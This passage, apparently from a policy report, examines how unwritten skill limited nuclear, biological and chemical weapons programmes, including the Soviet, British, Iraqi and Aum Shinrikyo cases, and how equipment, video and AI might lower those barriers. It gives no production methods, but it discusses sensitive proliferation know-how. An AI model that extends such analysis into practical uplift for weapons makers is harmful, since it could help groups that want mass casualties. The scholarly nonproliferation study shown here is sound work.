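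Production depended on similar judgement. Parts often arrived with small scratches, and discarding or fully testing them all would have cost too much, so the factories asked designers at the laboratories to decide whether each defect mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon. One source quoted in the chapter says the documentation had never been exact enough "to ensure replication", and that factory staff learned to make up for what was missing.

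These witnesses had an interest in the answer, because the United States was then debating a ban on nuclear tests, and designers who opposed a ban had reason to say that computers and documents could not replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, did not deny it either.

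That is a fair answer to the charge of bias, but nearly all the designers had worked on compact, highly refined weapons, where a small error could spoil the result. The physics of larger and simpler weapons is more forgiving, as the chapter acknowledges, so the ten years needed to train an American designer is weak evidence of how long a new nuclear state would need to build its first bomb.

### The Soviet Union and Britain

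Other countries' programmes are better evidence about first bombs. If a good description were enough, a state that had one should have been able to copy the bomb much faster than the Americans invented it. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the following approximate dates. "Close contact" means contact with people who had designed a successful weapon.

| Programme | Start | First test | Years taken | Close contact with earlier designers | Attempt to copy an earlier design |
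|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of one |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | No | No evidence of one |

The Soviet bomb project is the closest case to a test of what documents alone can do. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans tested in July 1945. The project had many other documents too. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a collection of excerpts from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, includes a 1944 letter in which the project's scientific head mentions about 3,000 pages of newly arrived espionage material. A physicist who joined the Soviet intelligence service after the war found about 10,000 pages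 in the service's safes.

Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's material in the second half of 1945. They already had their own ideas but decided that copying the design in it would be safer. Khariton first asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat "all the same calculations and experiments". The engineering was the most difficult part, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer to lead it.

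A strong rival explanation for the four years is that the Soviet Union had to create an entire nuclear industry in a country devastated by war. Even a perfect manual for the bomb would have been useless until that industry produced enough material. Dates alone can't show whether the designers or the factories delayed the test.

Khariton's remark is more helpful than the dates, but it can also be read in more than one way. A team working under Stalin from stolen papers had good reason to check every figure, even if the papers were complete. A team may repeat an experiment because a document is incomplete, or only because it doesn't trust the document. The need for an engineer with production experience is harder to explain by distrust, and suggests that some of the missing skill was in manufacturing.

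Britain had experienced scientists as well as written information. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles, before a 1946 American law ended the collaboration. They had agreed to leave the written records behind, so when Britain began its own project in 1947, they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating what one account calls "the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was especially useful because he remembered more than his colleagues and, unlike them, had taken documents with him.

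The hope was largely disappointed. In 1944 British planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The returning scientists could list the parts of the American bomb and explain the principle clearly, but even together they had not seen every kind of work at Los Alamos, and they did not know several of the methods for making the parts. The British design also ended up different from the American one. The Americans had assembled their bomb on the ground, but the British wanted to complete theirs in flight for safety, so they changed the design twice.

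The British programme took a year longer than the Soviet one, even though it had scientists who had returned from Los Alamos. Those scientists may still have helped, since other factors slowed the programme. Britain spent less on producing nuclear material, and other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff. The scientists had also left numerical results in America, so the programme had to repeat experiments to recover that explicit knowledge. The design changes came partly from a new safety requirement, which Britain would have had to meet however much Los Alamos experience its scientists had.

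MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against concluding that "it takes so many years to design a bomb". Even so, two capable states, both trying to copy a known device, met many practical problems that they could not solve from the descriptions they had. This supports the modest claim that a description of a product leaves out much of how to make it. It is weaker evidence that the missing part could never have been written down.

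The French and Chinese programs provide less evidence, because neither seems to have tried to copy an existing bomb. In the Chinese case, though, the Soviet Union made an unusual attempt to withhold tacit knowledge. It trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers, but its weapons designers in China said so little that their hosts remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviet experts left in 1960, the two weapons designers among them left behind shredded papers. The Chinese could still read and use these papers, and learned more from them than from the designers themselves.

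### Livermore's failed tests

Skill is easier to distinguish from access to materials in Livermore's early history than in any national programme after the first. The United States founded the laboratory in September 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written, and the laboratory drew its nuclear material from the American stockpile, so it did not have to build an industry to produce it. Only a small minority of the staff had designed a nuclear weapon before. The core of the early staff was about forty people from Berkeley, including some twenty physicists who had just finished their doctorates.

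Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed. The first bomb was so weak that it left its test tower standing. A year later, the laboratory's first hydrogen bomb produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955.

Dennis considers this an excellent example of how hard it is to build a weapon even with equal access to classified information. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and its first devices used an unfamiliar material, so an experienced team might also have failed with them. The Los Alamos records described how to make different weapons, so the tests don't show what would have happened if the new staff had followed those records closely. Experienced designers might have known not to attempt so much at once, in which case the missing skill was judgement about what to try.

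MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the foreign programmes had far less access to Los Alamos than Livermore did, yet their first tests all seem to have succeeded. This counts against a strong version of their own argument. Britain and the Soviet Union kept close to a proven design and Livermore did not, which suggests that caution can make up for much inexperience. Caution can't be the whole explanation, since France and China apparently developed their own designs.

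The 1953 failures are also a reason for caution about the Nth Country Experiment. Livermore's designers would hardly have tested devices they expected to fail, so those designs too must have looked credible on paper. Frank's verdict was still a prediction, but it deserves more confidence than the predictions of 1953, because by 1967 the laboratory had many more years of testing behind it and the recruits had worked on a type of bomb that had already exploded.

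### Pakistan, Libya and Iraq

If the reports are right, Pakistan was a nearly ideal test of how much a written weapon design helps. American officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb it had already tested. According to press reports that Dennis cites, China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. With both, Pakistan would have lacked mainly skill. Even so, an official commented that a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try", and according to one American account, Pakistan took several years to master the design.

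This account rests entirely on officials' remarks and news stories about a secret programme. Dennis twice adds the condition that the reports can be trusted, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say it is impossible to be sure what kind of help such programmes received. Outsiders also cannot tell when Pakistan first had a usable weapon, how complete the Chinese documents were, or how urgently the government wanted a finished bomb. The case fits the argument about tacit knowledge no better than it fits several other explanations.

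Libya is even weaker evidence. A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad, apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and notes that the government had already bought sophisticated conventional weapons that its armed forces could not operate. He argues that Libya, without experts of its own, would have depended on its supplier for every skill. This is plausible, but the complete system seems never to have arrived, and the programme ended before anyone could find out whether Libyans would have learned to use what they had bought.

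Inspectors learned much more about Iraq's nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War. It had begun in the mid-1970s with ample money and a fairly large technical workforce. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the Iraqis searched the published literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought much of the equipment they wanted from Western companies. They still had no bomb by 1991, and one assessment called the lack of skilled people the programme's "nuclear Achilles heel".

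Iraq's experience shows that a state can buy a machine without acquiring the ability to use it well. But other governments also hindered the programme. Israel bombed the country's main reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq to use a harder way of getting its fissile material, and foreign governments intercepted some of its purchases. Specialists disagree about how close Iraq was when the war stopped it. Dennis thinks that intelligence agencies misjudged the programme because they assumed Iraq would begin where other states had begun, when it was repeating methods from the Manhattan Project.

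States have often closed such gaps by training their own people. Carrigan finds that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for important work, but usually sent some of their first generation of scientists abroad to train. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. Their training was mostly in peaceful nuclear technology. Iran may be a partial exception, since Dennis refers to reports that it brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach one specialised skill.

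South Africa's route makes it harder to separate learning from people and reinventing, because a programme can learn a great deal from people who have never worked on a weapon and then have less to reinvent. The table above lists China as having had no close contact with earlier designers, yet thousands of its engineers had Soviet training. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this in general terms, naming civilian nuclear power and non-nuclear military work as other sources of relevant skill. A count of weapons designers who changed countries would therefore leave out much of the knowledge that moved.

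### Could the world forget how to make the bomb?

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article published for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Mackenzie and Spinardi argue that textbooks of nuclear physics will survive but weapons designers' tacit knowledge may not. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, that knowledge would be lost when they died, perhaps after two generations. A later state could recreate it, but only by a process much like the original invention. Mackenzie and Spinardi therefore reject as largely wrong the common belief that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the knowledge will always exist.

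They do not claim that this would make a nuclear-free world safe. Everyone would still know that the bomb is possible, so a government would not have to wonder, as governments did in 1940, whether the effort was worthwhile. It would also know which approaches had worked and could spend its money on those. Civilian nuclear industries would keep related skills alive. Their research also does not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could make a crude device reasonably quickly. With these qualifications, they are describing a longer and more uncertain path back to the bomb, and "uninvented" seems a misleading word for that.

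Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, raises a different objection. He argues that the skill is spread over many specialties and changes when practice changes. If so, it is not held only by a small group of designers and need not disappear when the last of them retires. A laboratory can lose one specialty and keep the others, or replace an old skill with a new one for the same purpose.

One such change began when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons. Designers had relied on full tests to correct their computer programs and train their successors. The government started a programme called Stockpile Stewardship to keep the existing weapons reliable without those tests. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* puts its budget at $4.5 billion a year at first and more than $8 billion later. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who has studied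 the weapons laboratories, describes younger scientists trying to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s and rewriting old programs for new computers.

These scientists have the old records but not the experience of the people who made them, and they have instruments and computers that those people lacked. As a result, what they learn is somewhat different from what their predecessors knew. A designer from 1970 might say that the art is dying and a younger colleague that it has changed into a different one, and both could be right about their own work.

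Sims's point weakens the idea that the knowledge would disappear neatly with one generation, but it does not show that a country could easily recover it after a long break. If a weapon needs many specialties, some would survive in civilian industry, but a disarmed state would have to rebuild many others and get them all to work together. Loss of tacit knowledge is also only one part of what would make disarmament hard to reverse. Ritchie (2023) concludes in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that reversal would be hardest if states took apart the whole system behind the weapons, including its materials, institutions and skills.

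### A cost in time

Dennis makes the more limited claim that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". He thinks a state will be difficult to stop if it has the resources and a civilian nuclear industry and puts the bomb ahead of other goals, and he gives North Korea as an example. The historical cases support this claim better than either of the stronger positions. Documents did not make the bomb easy to build for anyone, but several states that lacked experienced designers still built it.

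The conclusion applies less clearly to states that gave up or ran out of time. Most detailed histories cover programmes that succeeded, and looking only at successes will always suggest that missing skill can be overcome. Iraq's programme progressed slowly and was still unfinished when war and inspections ended it. Lack of skill did not stop Iraq by itself, but a faster programme might have finished before anyone could stop it. Dennis argues that if other governments can interrupt the learning as well as the supply of materials, they gain time for diplomacy and economic pressure to work.

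## Biological and chemical weapons programmes: skill, teams and management

Biological weapons programmes face no initial obstacle comparable to obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium. Much of the equipment has medical and industrial uses, and scientists publish a great deal of the relevant research. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tries to explain why the known programmes nevertheless achieved so little for the time and money they spent.

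She compares five of them, using published histories, archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She concludes that a programme's success depended less on access to materials, written information and equipment than on whether people with the right skills could work together for long enough, under managers who let them share what they learned. The time and cost estimates below and the verdicts in the last column are hers.

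| Programme | Time and estimated cost | Main troubles inside the organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 years, about $700 million | About a dozen agencies with a say, repeated reorganisation, low priority | A small arsenal that did not meet military needs |
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, $35 billion | Scattered institutes, political interference, secrecy | Weapons based on familiar agents, but not the new generation planned in the 1970s |
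| Iraq | 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | Staff chosen for loyalty, violent interference, interruptions | No effective weapon |
| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | A director who diverted resources for personal gain | Poisons for assassination |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | 6 years, about $10 million | Inflated progress reports, fear of the police, a change of site | No effective weapon |

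The costs are rough and come from different decades. Still, the two superpowers could get nearly any material, paper or machine they wanted, and both programmes disappointed their funders. This is good evidence that access was not enough. It is weaker evidence of how much access matters, because the table includes no group that had skilled, well-managed teams but lacked the materials.

### How know-how gets stuck

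Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation begins with the laboratory staff. In 2012 the journal *Science* published an eight-page article on a bird flu experiment, after a long public argument about whether terrorists could copy the work from the text. Philip Egert repeats her account of the experiment in his review in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), a published discussion of her book. By that account, the team spent ten years preparing the experiment and four more carrying it out, and its scientists, junior researchers and technicians learned far more in that time than the article could hold. A copier would need less than fourteen years, since some of that time must have gone on questions that the article answers, but the article would not supply a team with that experience.

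Such know-how spreads only when colleagues work near each other or move between departments, and trust each other enough to admit that something has gone wrong. Weapons programmes usually restrict this contact. Managers divide the work into compartments, so that each employee knows only one part and a spy or defector can reveal little. The Soviet authorities even decided against direct links between institutes at the same level. If one team changed its procedure to suit its own equipment and forgot to write the change down, the next team received instructions that did not work and had nobody to ask, whereas the British laser builders of the 1970s could telephone someone for help.

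Moving the work to a new site causes similar trouble even when nobody is hiding anything. The new team has different equipment and only some of the old staff, so it has to relearn part of what the old team knew. According to Egert's review, both superpowers suffered long delays, repeated failures and extra costs when they transferred work between facilities.

Sending an expert along with the documents may not be enough. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on research about companies by Linda Argote and Paul Ingram, who describe an organisation's knowledge as a set of connections among people, tasks and tools. Lynn Eden, in her introduction to the roundtable, quotes their finding that connections involving people are harder to transfer than the people themselves. One Berkeley graduate could apparently bring enough knowledge to get a cyclotron working in Washington, but a project that depends on several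 specialities would also have to move the working relationships or build new ones.

A large project also needs a manager to coordinate its parts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites General Groves of the Manhattan Project as a manager who protected his scientists' funding by keeping politicians informed about what they could and could not do. The American biological programme had no such manager, and she blames this for projects that stopped and started as political support came and went. The United States therefore had excellent scientists and relatively little political terror, but lacked the continuity that lets a team build on its earlier work.

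In the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and in Aum Shinrikyo, failure could bring severe punishment, so frightened staff sometimes reported results they had not obtained. A false report can do more harm than an admitted failure because other people plan their work around it. It also hides the mistake, so the organisation cannot correct it or learn from it.

Ouagrham-Gormley's article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), which preceded the book, argues that these problems are worst in covert programmes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans these weapons, has no inspection system, and critics often say that it merely drove the remaining programmes underground. She agrees that it did, and counts this as a kind of success. Hidden programmes are harder to find, but they also tend to choose staff for loyalty, split them between sites and cut them off from outside colleagues. She favours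 adding inspections, partly because they interrupt the work even when they find nothing, and a team that has to pack up in a hurry may lose changes it never wrote down.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet programme was the largest and longest. By the 1960s it had achieved about as much as the American programme, despite a head start of twenty years. After 1972 the government secretly expanded it enormously, but in two decades it did not produce the weapons based on genetically engineered agents that the government wanted. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes both disappointments to the way the state ran the programme. Stalin's favoured biologist, Trofim Lysenko, had helped to remove many competent scientists. Later the security service, the Communist Party and the official trade unions all had representatives in every facility, and they interfered in scientific decisions.

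Another possible explanation for the second disappointment is that genetic engineering was new in the 1970s, and even a well-run programme might have failed to turn it into a weapon by 1990. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, wonders how the Soviet programme produced anything useful when it had so many problems. Its failure is therefore a poor test of what a better-run programme could do with genetic engineering.

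The Soviet programme did produce a great deal by some measures. Eden cites a newspaper report of a defector's claim that the country made hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria after signing the treaty. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who has written on nuclear programmes, asks how this was possible if the organisation was, in the book's words, "the complete opposite" of what efficient use of knowledge requires. The book's brief explanation is that the Soviet Union had a long tradition of research in the relevant sciences. Hymans thinks this is incomplete, because Iraq also began with reasonably good scientists and wasted them. He suggests that the Soviet programme was so large and confused that its scientists could avoid Moscow's attention, while the small Iraqi team could not avoid Saddam Hussein's.

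Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that Soviet scientists had little autonomy, and that autonomy doesn't guarantee good work. South Africa's government left its programme almost entirely alone, and the director, Wouter Basson, used this freedom to enrich himself. She credits the Soviet successes to certain facility directors and politicians who worked around the system, but says that divisions between institutes kept their improvements from spreading.

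Her reply is believable, but it shows a weakness in the theory. If a director can rescue a badly organised programme or ruin a free one, someone assessing a new programme would have to know a great deal about its managers before predicting anything. Her framework has about eight factors, three inside the programme and five outside, and she applies it to five cases. Montgomery asked for a table of every case against every factor. She answered that the factors interact in such complex ways that a table might oversimplify the argument. She may be right, but a framework with more factors than cases can explain almost any outcome afterwards.

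The verdicts also depend on what counts as success. Hymans complains that the book never says clearly when a state has acquired a biological weapon, though a footnote defines an effective weapon as one that "when delivered can produce mass casualty effects". By that definition the United States and the Soviet Union both succeeded, regardless of what their generals thought of the results, and the other three programmes failed. South Africa's programme looks more successful if it is judged by what it was ordered to do. Hymans notes that its main task was to supply means of assassination, and that death squads linked to the apartheid government used them extensively.

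A more worrying example is the 1979 accident at Sverdlovsk, when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility. Hymans writes that it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't count the anthrax as a weapon, because the Soviet Union was still developing it and finished only in the early 1980s, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. She is right that an accident is not a usable weapon, but Hymans's point about standards still holds. An army wants predictable effects and safety for its own troops, while a group that wants only to kill may settle for much less. A programme's failure to satisfy its generals for decades is therefore less reassuring about terrorists than it appears.

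### How long the skill lasts

When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists lost their secure jobs, and Western governments worried that hostile states or terrorists would hire them. Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, examined this risk using the case of a former weapons facility in Kazakhstan. Her paper *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* notes that little was yet understood about how such skills would move from one place to another. In *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006), she argues that existing accounts of tacit knowledge were not enough to judge the threat or design a policy, and that officials also needed ways to measure how the scientists' know-how faded over time.

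If an idle weapons scientist's skills fade within two or three years, a government can reduce the danger by paying for a short period of other work, but if they last for twenty, it has to think about the rest of the scientist's career. Vogel's request for new measures implies that the officials running the aid programmes had no reliable way to tell how long the skills last.

Technical knowledge can fade in several ways at once. A person who stops practising a manual skill may recover it fairly quickly with practice. A team's shared knowledge may be lost sooner, when the team separates. Documents last longest, but they become harder to use as the people who could explain them retire. Alex Spelling's review gives an example from outside biology. In the early 2000s the US government wanted to resume production of a foam for Trident nuclear warheads, after many of the specialists had left, and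 met technical problems and rising costs. This happened even though the country had made the material before, had money, and was running a legal programme it didn't need to hide. The case shows that such knowledge can be lost within a working lifetime, but not how quickly the loss occurred.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that American aid may have slowed the decay of Soviet skills, because it often paid scientists to stay at their old institutes with their old colleagues, doing defensive research on many of the same organisms. She would have preferred to help them leave the field. Dispersing a team probably destroys its shared knowledge faster, but it could also leave individual scientists poorer and angrier, with fading skills they could still sell. Without the measures Vogel asked for, it is hard to say which policy was riskier.

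### Aum Shinrikyo

States can keep a disappointing programme going for decades. Aum Shinrikyo, the non-state group whose attempt to develop such weapons is best documented, began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, renamed himself Shoko Asahara and had about 10,000 followers in Japan by 1995. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how Asahara first promised to prevent an apocalypse, then taught that only his followers would survive it, and finally decided that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, in which the group spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

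Most of what outsiders know about Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work comes from a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The project's report was first published as Yuki, Hough and colleagues' *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Danzig, Sageman and colleagues' *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), the second edition, added further information from insiders. The researchers interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the group, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, believes nobody had questioned these people in detail about the biological programme before. The Japanese authorities had concentrated on the chemical programme because it had killed people.

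Aum seemed to have much of what a small group would need. It owned about two dozen properties, spent millions of dollars on weapons and had graduates among its senior members. The head of the biological work had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then done doctoral research, and another leader was a physician. Bleek credits them with some relevant expertise, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley classes the staff as novices because their education was general and they had no practical experience of the task. Both descriptions are fair, so the word "graduate" needs care in discussions of who could use a technical document.

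The group began its biological attacks in 1990, soon after the election. The attacks harmed nobody, as far as anyone knows, and the police did not notice them. That autumn the police arrested three leaders for fraud in a land purchase. Their followers took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled the biological and chemical facilities. The group resumed its biological work in 1992 with a different agent and made more attempts in 1993, again without any known human casualties.

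The chemical work had a very different outcome. The group was already building facilities in 1990, and it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news account of the report's launch, says the two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* attributes thirteen of the deaths to the Tokyo attack and says police raids ended the programme after they began two days later.

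Danzig explained the contrast at the launch mainly by the kind of skill each task required. He said biological work needs a "hands-on feel", whereas someone with suitable training in chemistry can "follow the recipe". The head of the biological programme had also trained in a different branch of microbiology from the one the work required, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that knowledge of one kind of organism transfers poorly to another. Together, these points suggest that the usefulness of a written procedure varies with the subject, and that it most helps readers whose training has already taught them what it leaves out.

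The report's organisational explanations resemble those for the state programmes. A handful of leaders ran the projects and did much of the daily work themselves, including driving the trucks. This limited the number of people who knew what was happening, but it also meant that the leaders judged their own progress, and they often exaggerated their success to please Asahara. The report calls police pressure "remarkably lax", but it still made the group shelve its weapons programmes several times. Egert, citing Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, adds that the group lost some of its know-how when it moved from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

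Asahara's interests made things worse. Bleek describes short attention spans and a taste for science fiction. Members went to an archive in Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's papers on earthquake machines, and the group bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Yet Danzig found it striking that the group kept returning to biological weapons after failing. Persistence helps only if a group learns from its failures, which is difficult when its leaders report success to their master.

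None of these organisational faults alone can explain why the chemical programme killed people and the biological one did not. Both had the same leader and much the same secrecy and habit of pleasing Asahara, and both faced the same police. If bad management were decisive, both should have failed. The difference must lie partly in the tasks, the training of the people assigned to them, or the equipment and materials they could obtain. CNAS reports that those for the chemical work were relatively easy to get, so even this unusually close comparison does not isolate the effect of skill.

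Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could answer that bad management does more harm where the work is less predictable. Living organisms change and respond to their surroundings, so staff have to notice problems and discuss them honestly, which Aum's members could not easily do. That is plausible, and it would make management and tacit skill parts of the same obstacle. But Bleek thinks the biological effort had so many problems, of access as well as skill, that solving any one would have left others. Better management might have improved the effort's chances without being enough for it to succeed.

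Asahara suspected that American officials had exaggerated how easy biological weapons are to make, to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Montgomery half-seriously proposes letting such groups waste their time. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that the weapons are very difficult but not impossible to make, and that leaving a group undisturbed would give it the stable conditions it needs to learn.

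### Few cases and poor records

This debate relies heavily on the case of Aum. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and release them as an aerosol, Aum's and the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, describes how the group became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism and came to appear in military training manuals. Very few groups resemble Aum, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself says that its wealth, structure and settled surroundings made it more like a state than like most terrorist organisations.

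These peculiarities affect the estimate in both directions. A group on the run would have less time and money than Aum and would probably do worse. A smaller, calmer group with one properly trained member might do better, and Bleek warns that future groups may be less inept. Egert thinks that many groups would not try at all, because ordinary explosives are cheaper and more certain. In a CNAS press release (2011), the columnist David Ignatius sums up the report's warning by comparing such cults to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless and some are loaded. One group's failure is weak evidence of how many others are dangerous.

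The records are doubtful. Former members of Aum were recalling events some two decades old, and several were prisoners with reasons to present themselves in a certain way. Former Soviet scientists may exaggerate the difficulty of their work out of pride, or understate its success out of caution. Documents from the time are only a partial check, because staff who feared punishment falsified results. Iraq's records have the same defect. Historians therefore can't take reports of success in such archives at face value, and if they find none, the programme may have hidden its work well.

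The set of known programmes is also biased, probably towards failures, unlike the nuclear histories. Arrests revealed Aum's programme, inspections revealed Iraq's, and South Africa's and the Soviet Union's came to light around the time their governments fell. A state that made a biological or chemical weapon, never used it and kept it secret would be missing from the table. A successful large attack would be much harder to overlook, so this bias matters more for judging states than terrorists.

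Finally, all five programmes are old. They ended before researchers could watch a technique on video or hire companies to do much of their routine work, and decades before anyone ran a trial of AI help for novices. Vogel (2013) lists basic questions that needed more public discussion, including how advances in the life sciences alter the threat. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects that new tools will demand new skills, and that experienced teams will therefore still be needed. Eden, who admires Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, was less willing to assume this. A much easier method of editing genes appeared as the book was being finished, and Eden asks which kinds of skill and management such a tool still requires and which it makes unnecessary.

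## How unwritten skill becomes easier to acquire

A technique can come to require much less skill even if it changes little. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which forensic laboratories use for DNA fingerprinting, copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to study. Dennis writes that when PCR was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", who had learned to make the reaction work through training and experience. The procedure later became standard, and companies built it into a machine. A laboratory that buys the machine still has to train its staff to use it, but none of them need to have studied with PCR's inventor, Kary Mullis.

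Nobody had to describe the skill of the technician's golden hands in words for this to happen. Some of that skill was probably somatic, in Collins's terms, and the machine removed the need to learn it. An early estimate of how many people could run PCR, based on the number of gifted technicians, would soon have been far too low.

Dennis does not say how long the change took, or how much of it came from the machine rather than from a better understanding of the reaction. PCR is also a favourable case, because so many laboratories wanted to copy DNA that companies could expect to sell them a machine. A procedure that only a few laboratories perform offers no such market, though some of its steps may be common ones that existing equipment already handles.

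Codification means turning know-how into instructions, standard equipment or software that others can use. With PCR, designers built the skill into equipment. People can also show a skill on video, or write it down once somebody has worked out what the expert does. A beginner who uses a machine may never need the old skill, but one who learns from a video or manual still has to practise.

### Skill built into equipment

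In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye described synthetic biology as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Synthetic biologists try to make living things easier to engineer, partly by assembling them from standard parts. If they succeeded completely, much of the unwritten skill in biology would become unnecessary, as it did with PCR, because it would be built into parts that anyone could order.

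Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) quote that description in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* and doubt that the field was anywhere near this goal. They had attended scientific and policy meetings for years, and in February 2014 they brought 23 scientists, policy experts, journalists and social scientists together in London to discuss their draft. The synthetic biologists at the workshop accepted that standard parts and machines had made some stages of production in other branches of engineering less dependent on a few highly trained people, but they did not expect skill to become irrelevant. Somebody still has to find faults, run complicated equipment and coordinate specialists, and some of the work may become harder. They gave the example of aircraft, which members of the public cannot build even though engineers build them systematically from well-understood parts.

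The standard biological parts of the time were also unreliable. Jefferson and colleagues cite the researcher Cockerton, who in 2009 observed two student teams in iGEM, an annual competition to engineer living cells. Many of the parts did not work as described, and laboratories could not always reproduce each other's results, even when those results were described in the standard form. This evidence is now old, and parts can improve, as PCR did. The aircraft comparison is less dated because it doesn't depend on the parts being unreliable. A PCR machine performs one procedure, and its owner still has to decide what to copy, prepare the sample and judge the result.

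Laboratory robots extend the same idea to longer sequences of work. Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, written for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, describes automated systems in pharmaceutical companies and well-funded research laboratories. Experts adjust each system over many rounds until it reproduces choices that an experienced scientist makes without thinking, such as how fast to dispense a particular liquid. The user then benefits from the experts' skill without having it, but experts must calibrate the system again for each new workflow.

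Olvera concludes that these are purpose-built facilities, not general tools that a novice could use. She expects automated laboratories to take over more skilled work as they become more numerous and varied. But if an expert has to spend months tuning each workflow, automation will mostly help people who want to do what many others already do.

### Skill shown on video

Filming a technique is much cheaper than having a robot perform it. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial on tacit knowledge, mentions the *Journal of Visualized Experiments*, which requires scientists to film their techniques as well as describe them. In a comment below the editorial, the video journal's publisher wrote that video avoids most problems of reproducibility. He disclosed his interest but gave no figures to support the claim.

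Some of the failures in the earlier replication studies look like ones that video could have prevented. A few seconds of film would have shown the British laser builders where to put the capacitor, and a film of Checkhov at work might have shown him greasing the thread. Video helps with Collins's "mismatched saliences" because a camera records details an expert would not think to mention.

But the viewer still has to notice them, and an editor would probably cut most of the tiny adjustments from which the Glasgow physicists learned patience. A film also cannot correct its viewers, who may copy every visible movement and still hold a tool wrongly. Olvera says that AI systems can now comment on laboratory work from live video, which would supply some of that correction, but she does not report how well they do it.

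The Nature editorial distinguishes know-how that authors knowingly leave out from details that neither teacher nor pupil realised were important. Authors sometimes withhold the first kind deliberately, or omit it because the journal has no room, and they could add it. Longer articles won't help much with the second kind, since the author would have to discover the detail before writing it down.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that some personal know-how is entirely unconscious, and that people pass it on only by working side by side for a long time, often without either of them realising it. If so, interviewing experts will miss this know-how. But a good record of what experts do may capture it, because they still use skills they cannot describe.

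### A guide drawn from tutors' transcripts

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on the teaching of arithmetic. It examined whether a language model could work out experts' unstated methods from examples, and whether novices could use the result.

They took their examples from an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, which collected 700 real online conversations between tutors and children in the first five years of school. Each extract ended with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Experienced teachers wrote what they would have said instead. Wang's team also interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide on a reply, and condensed their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

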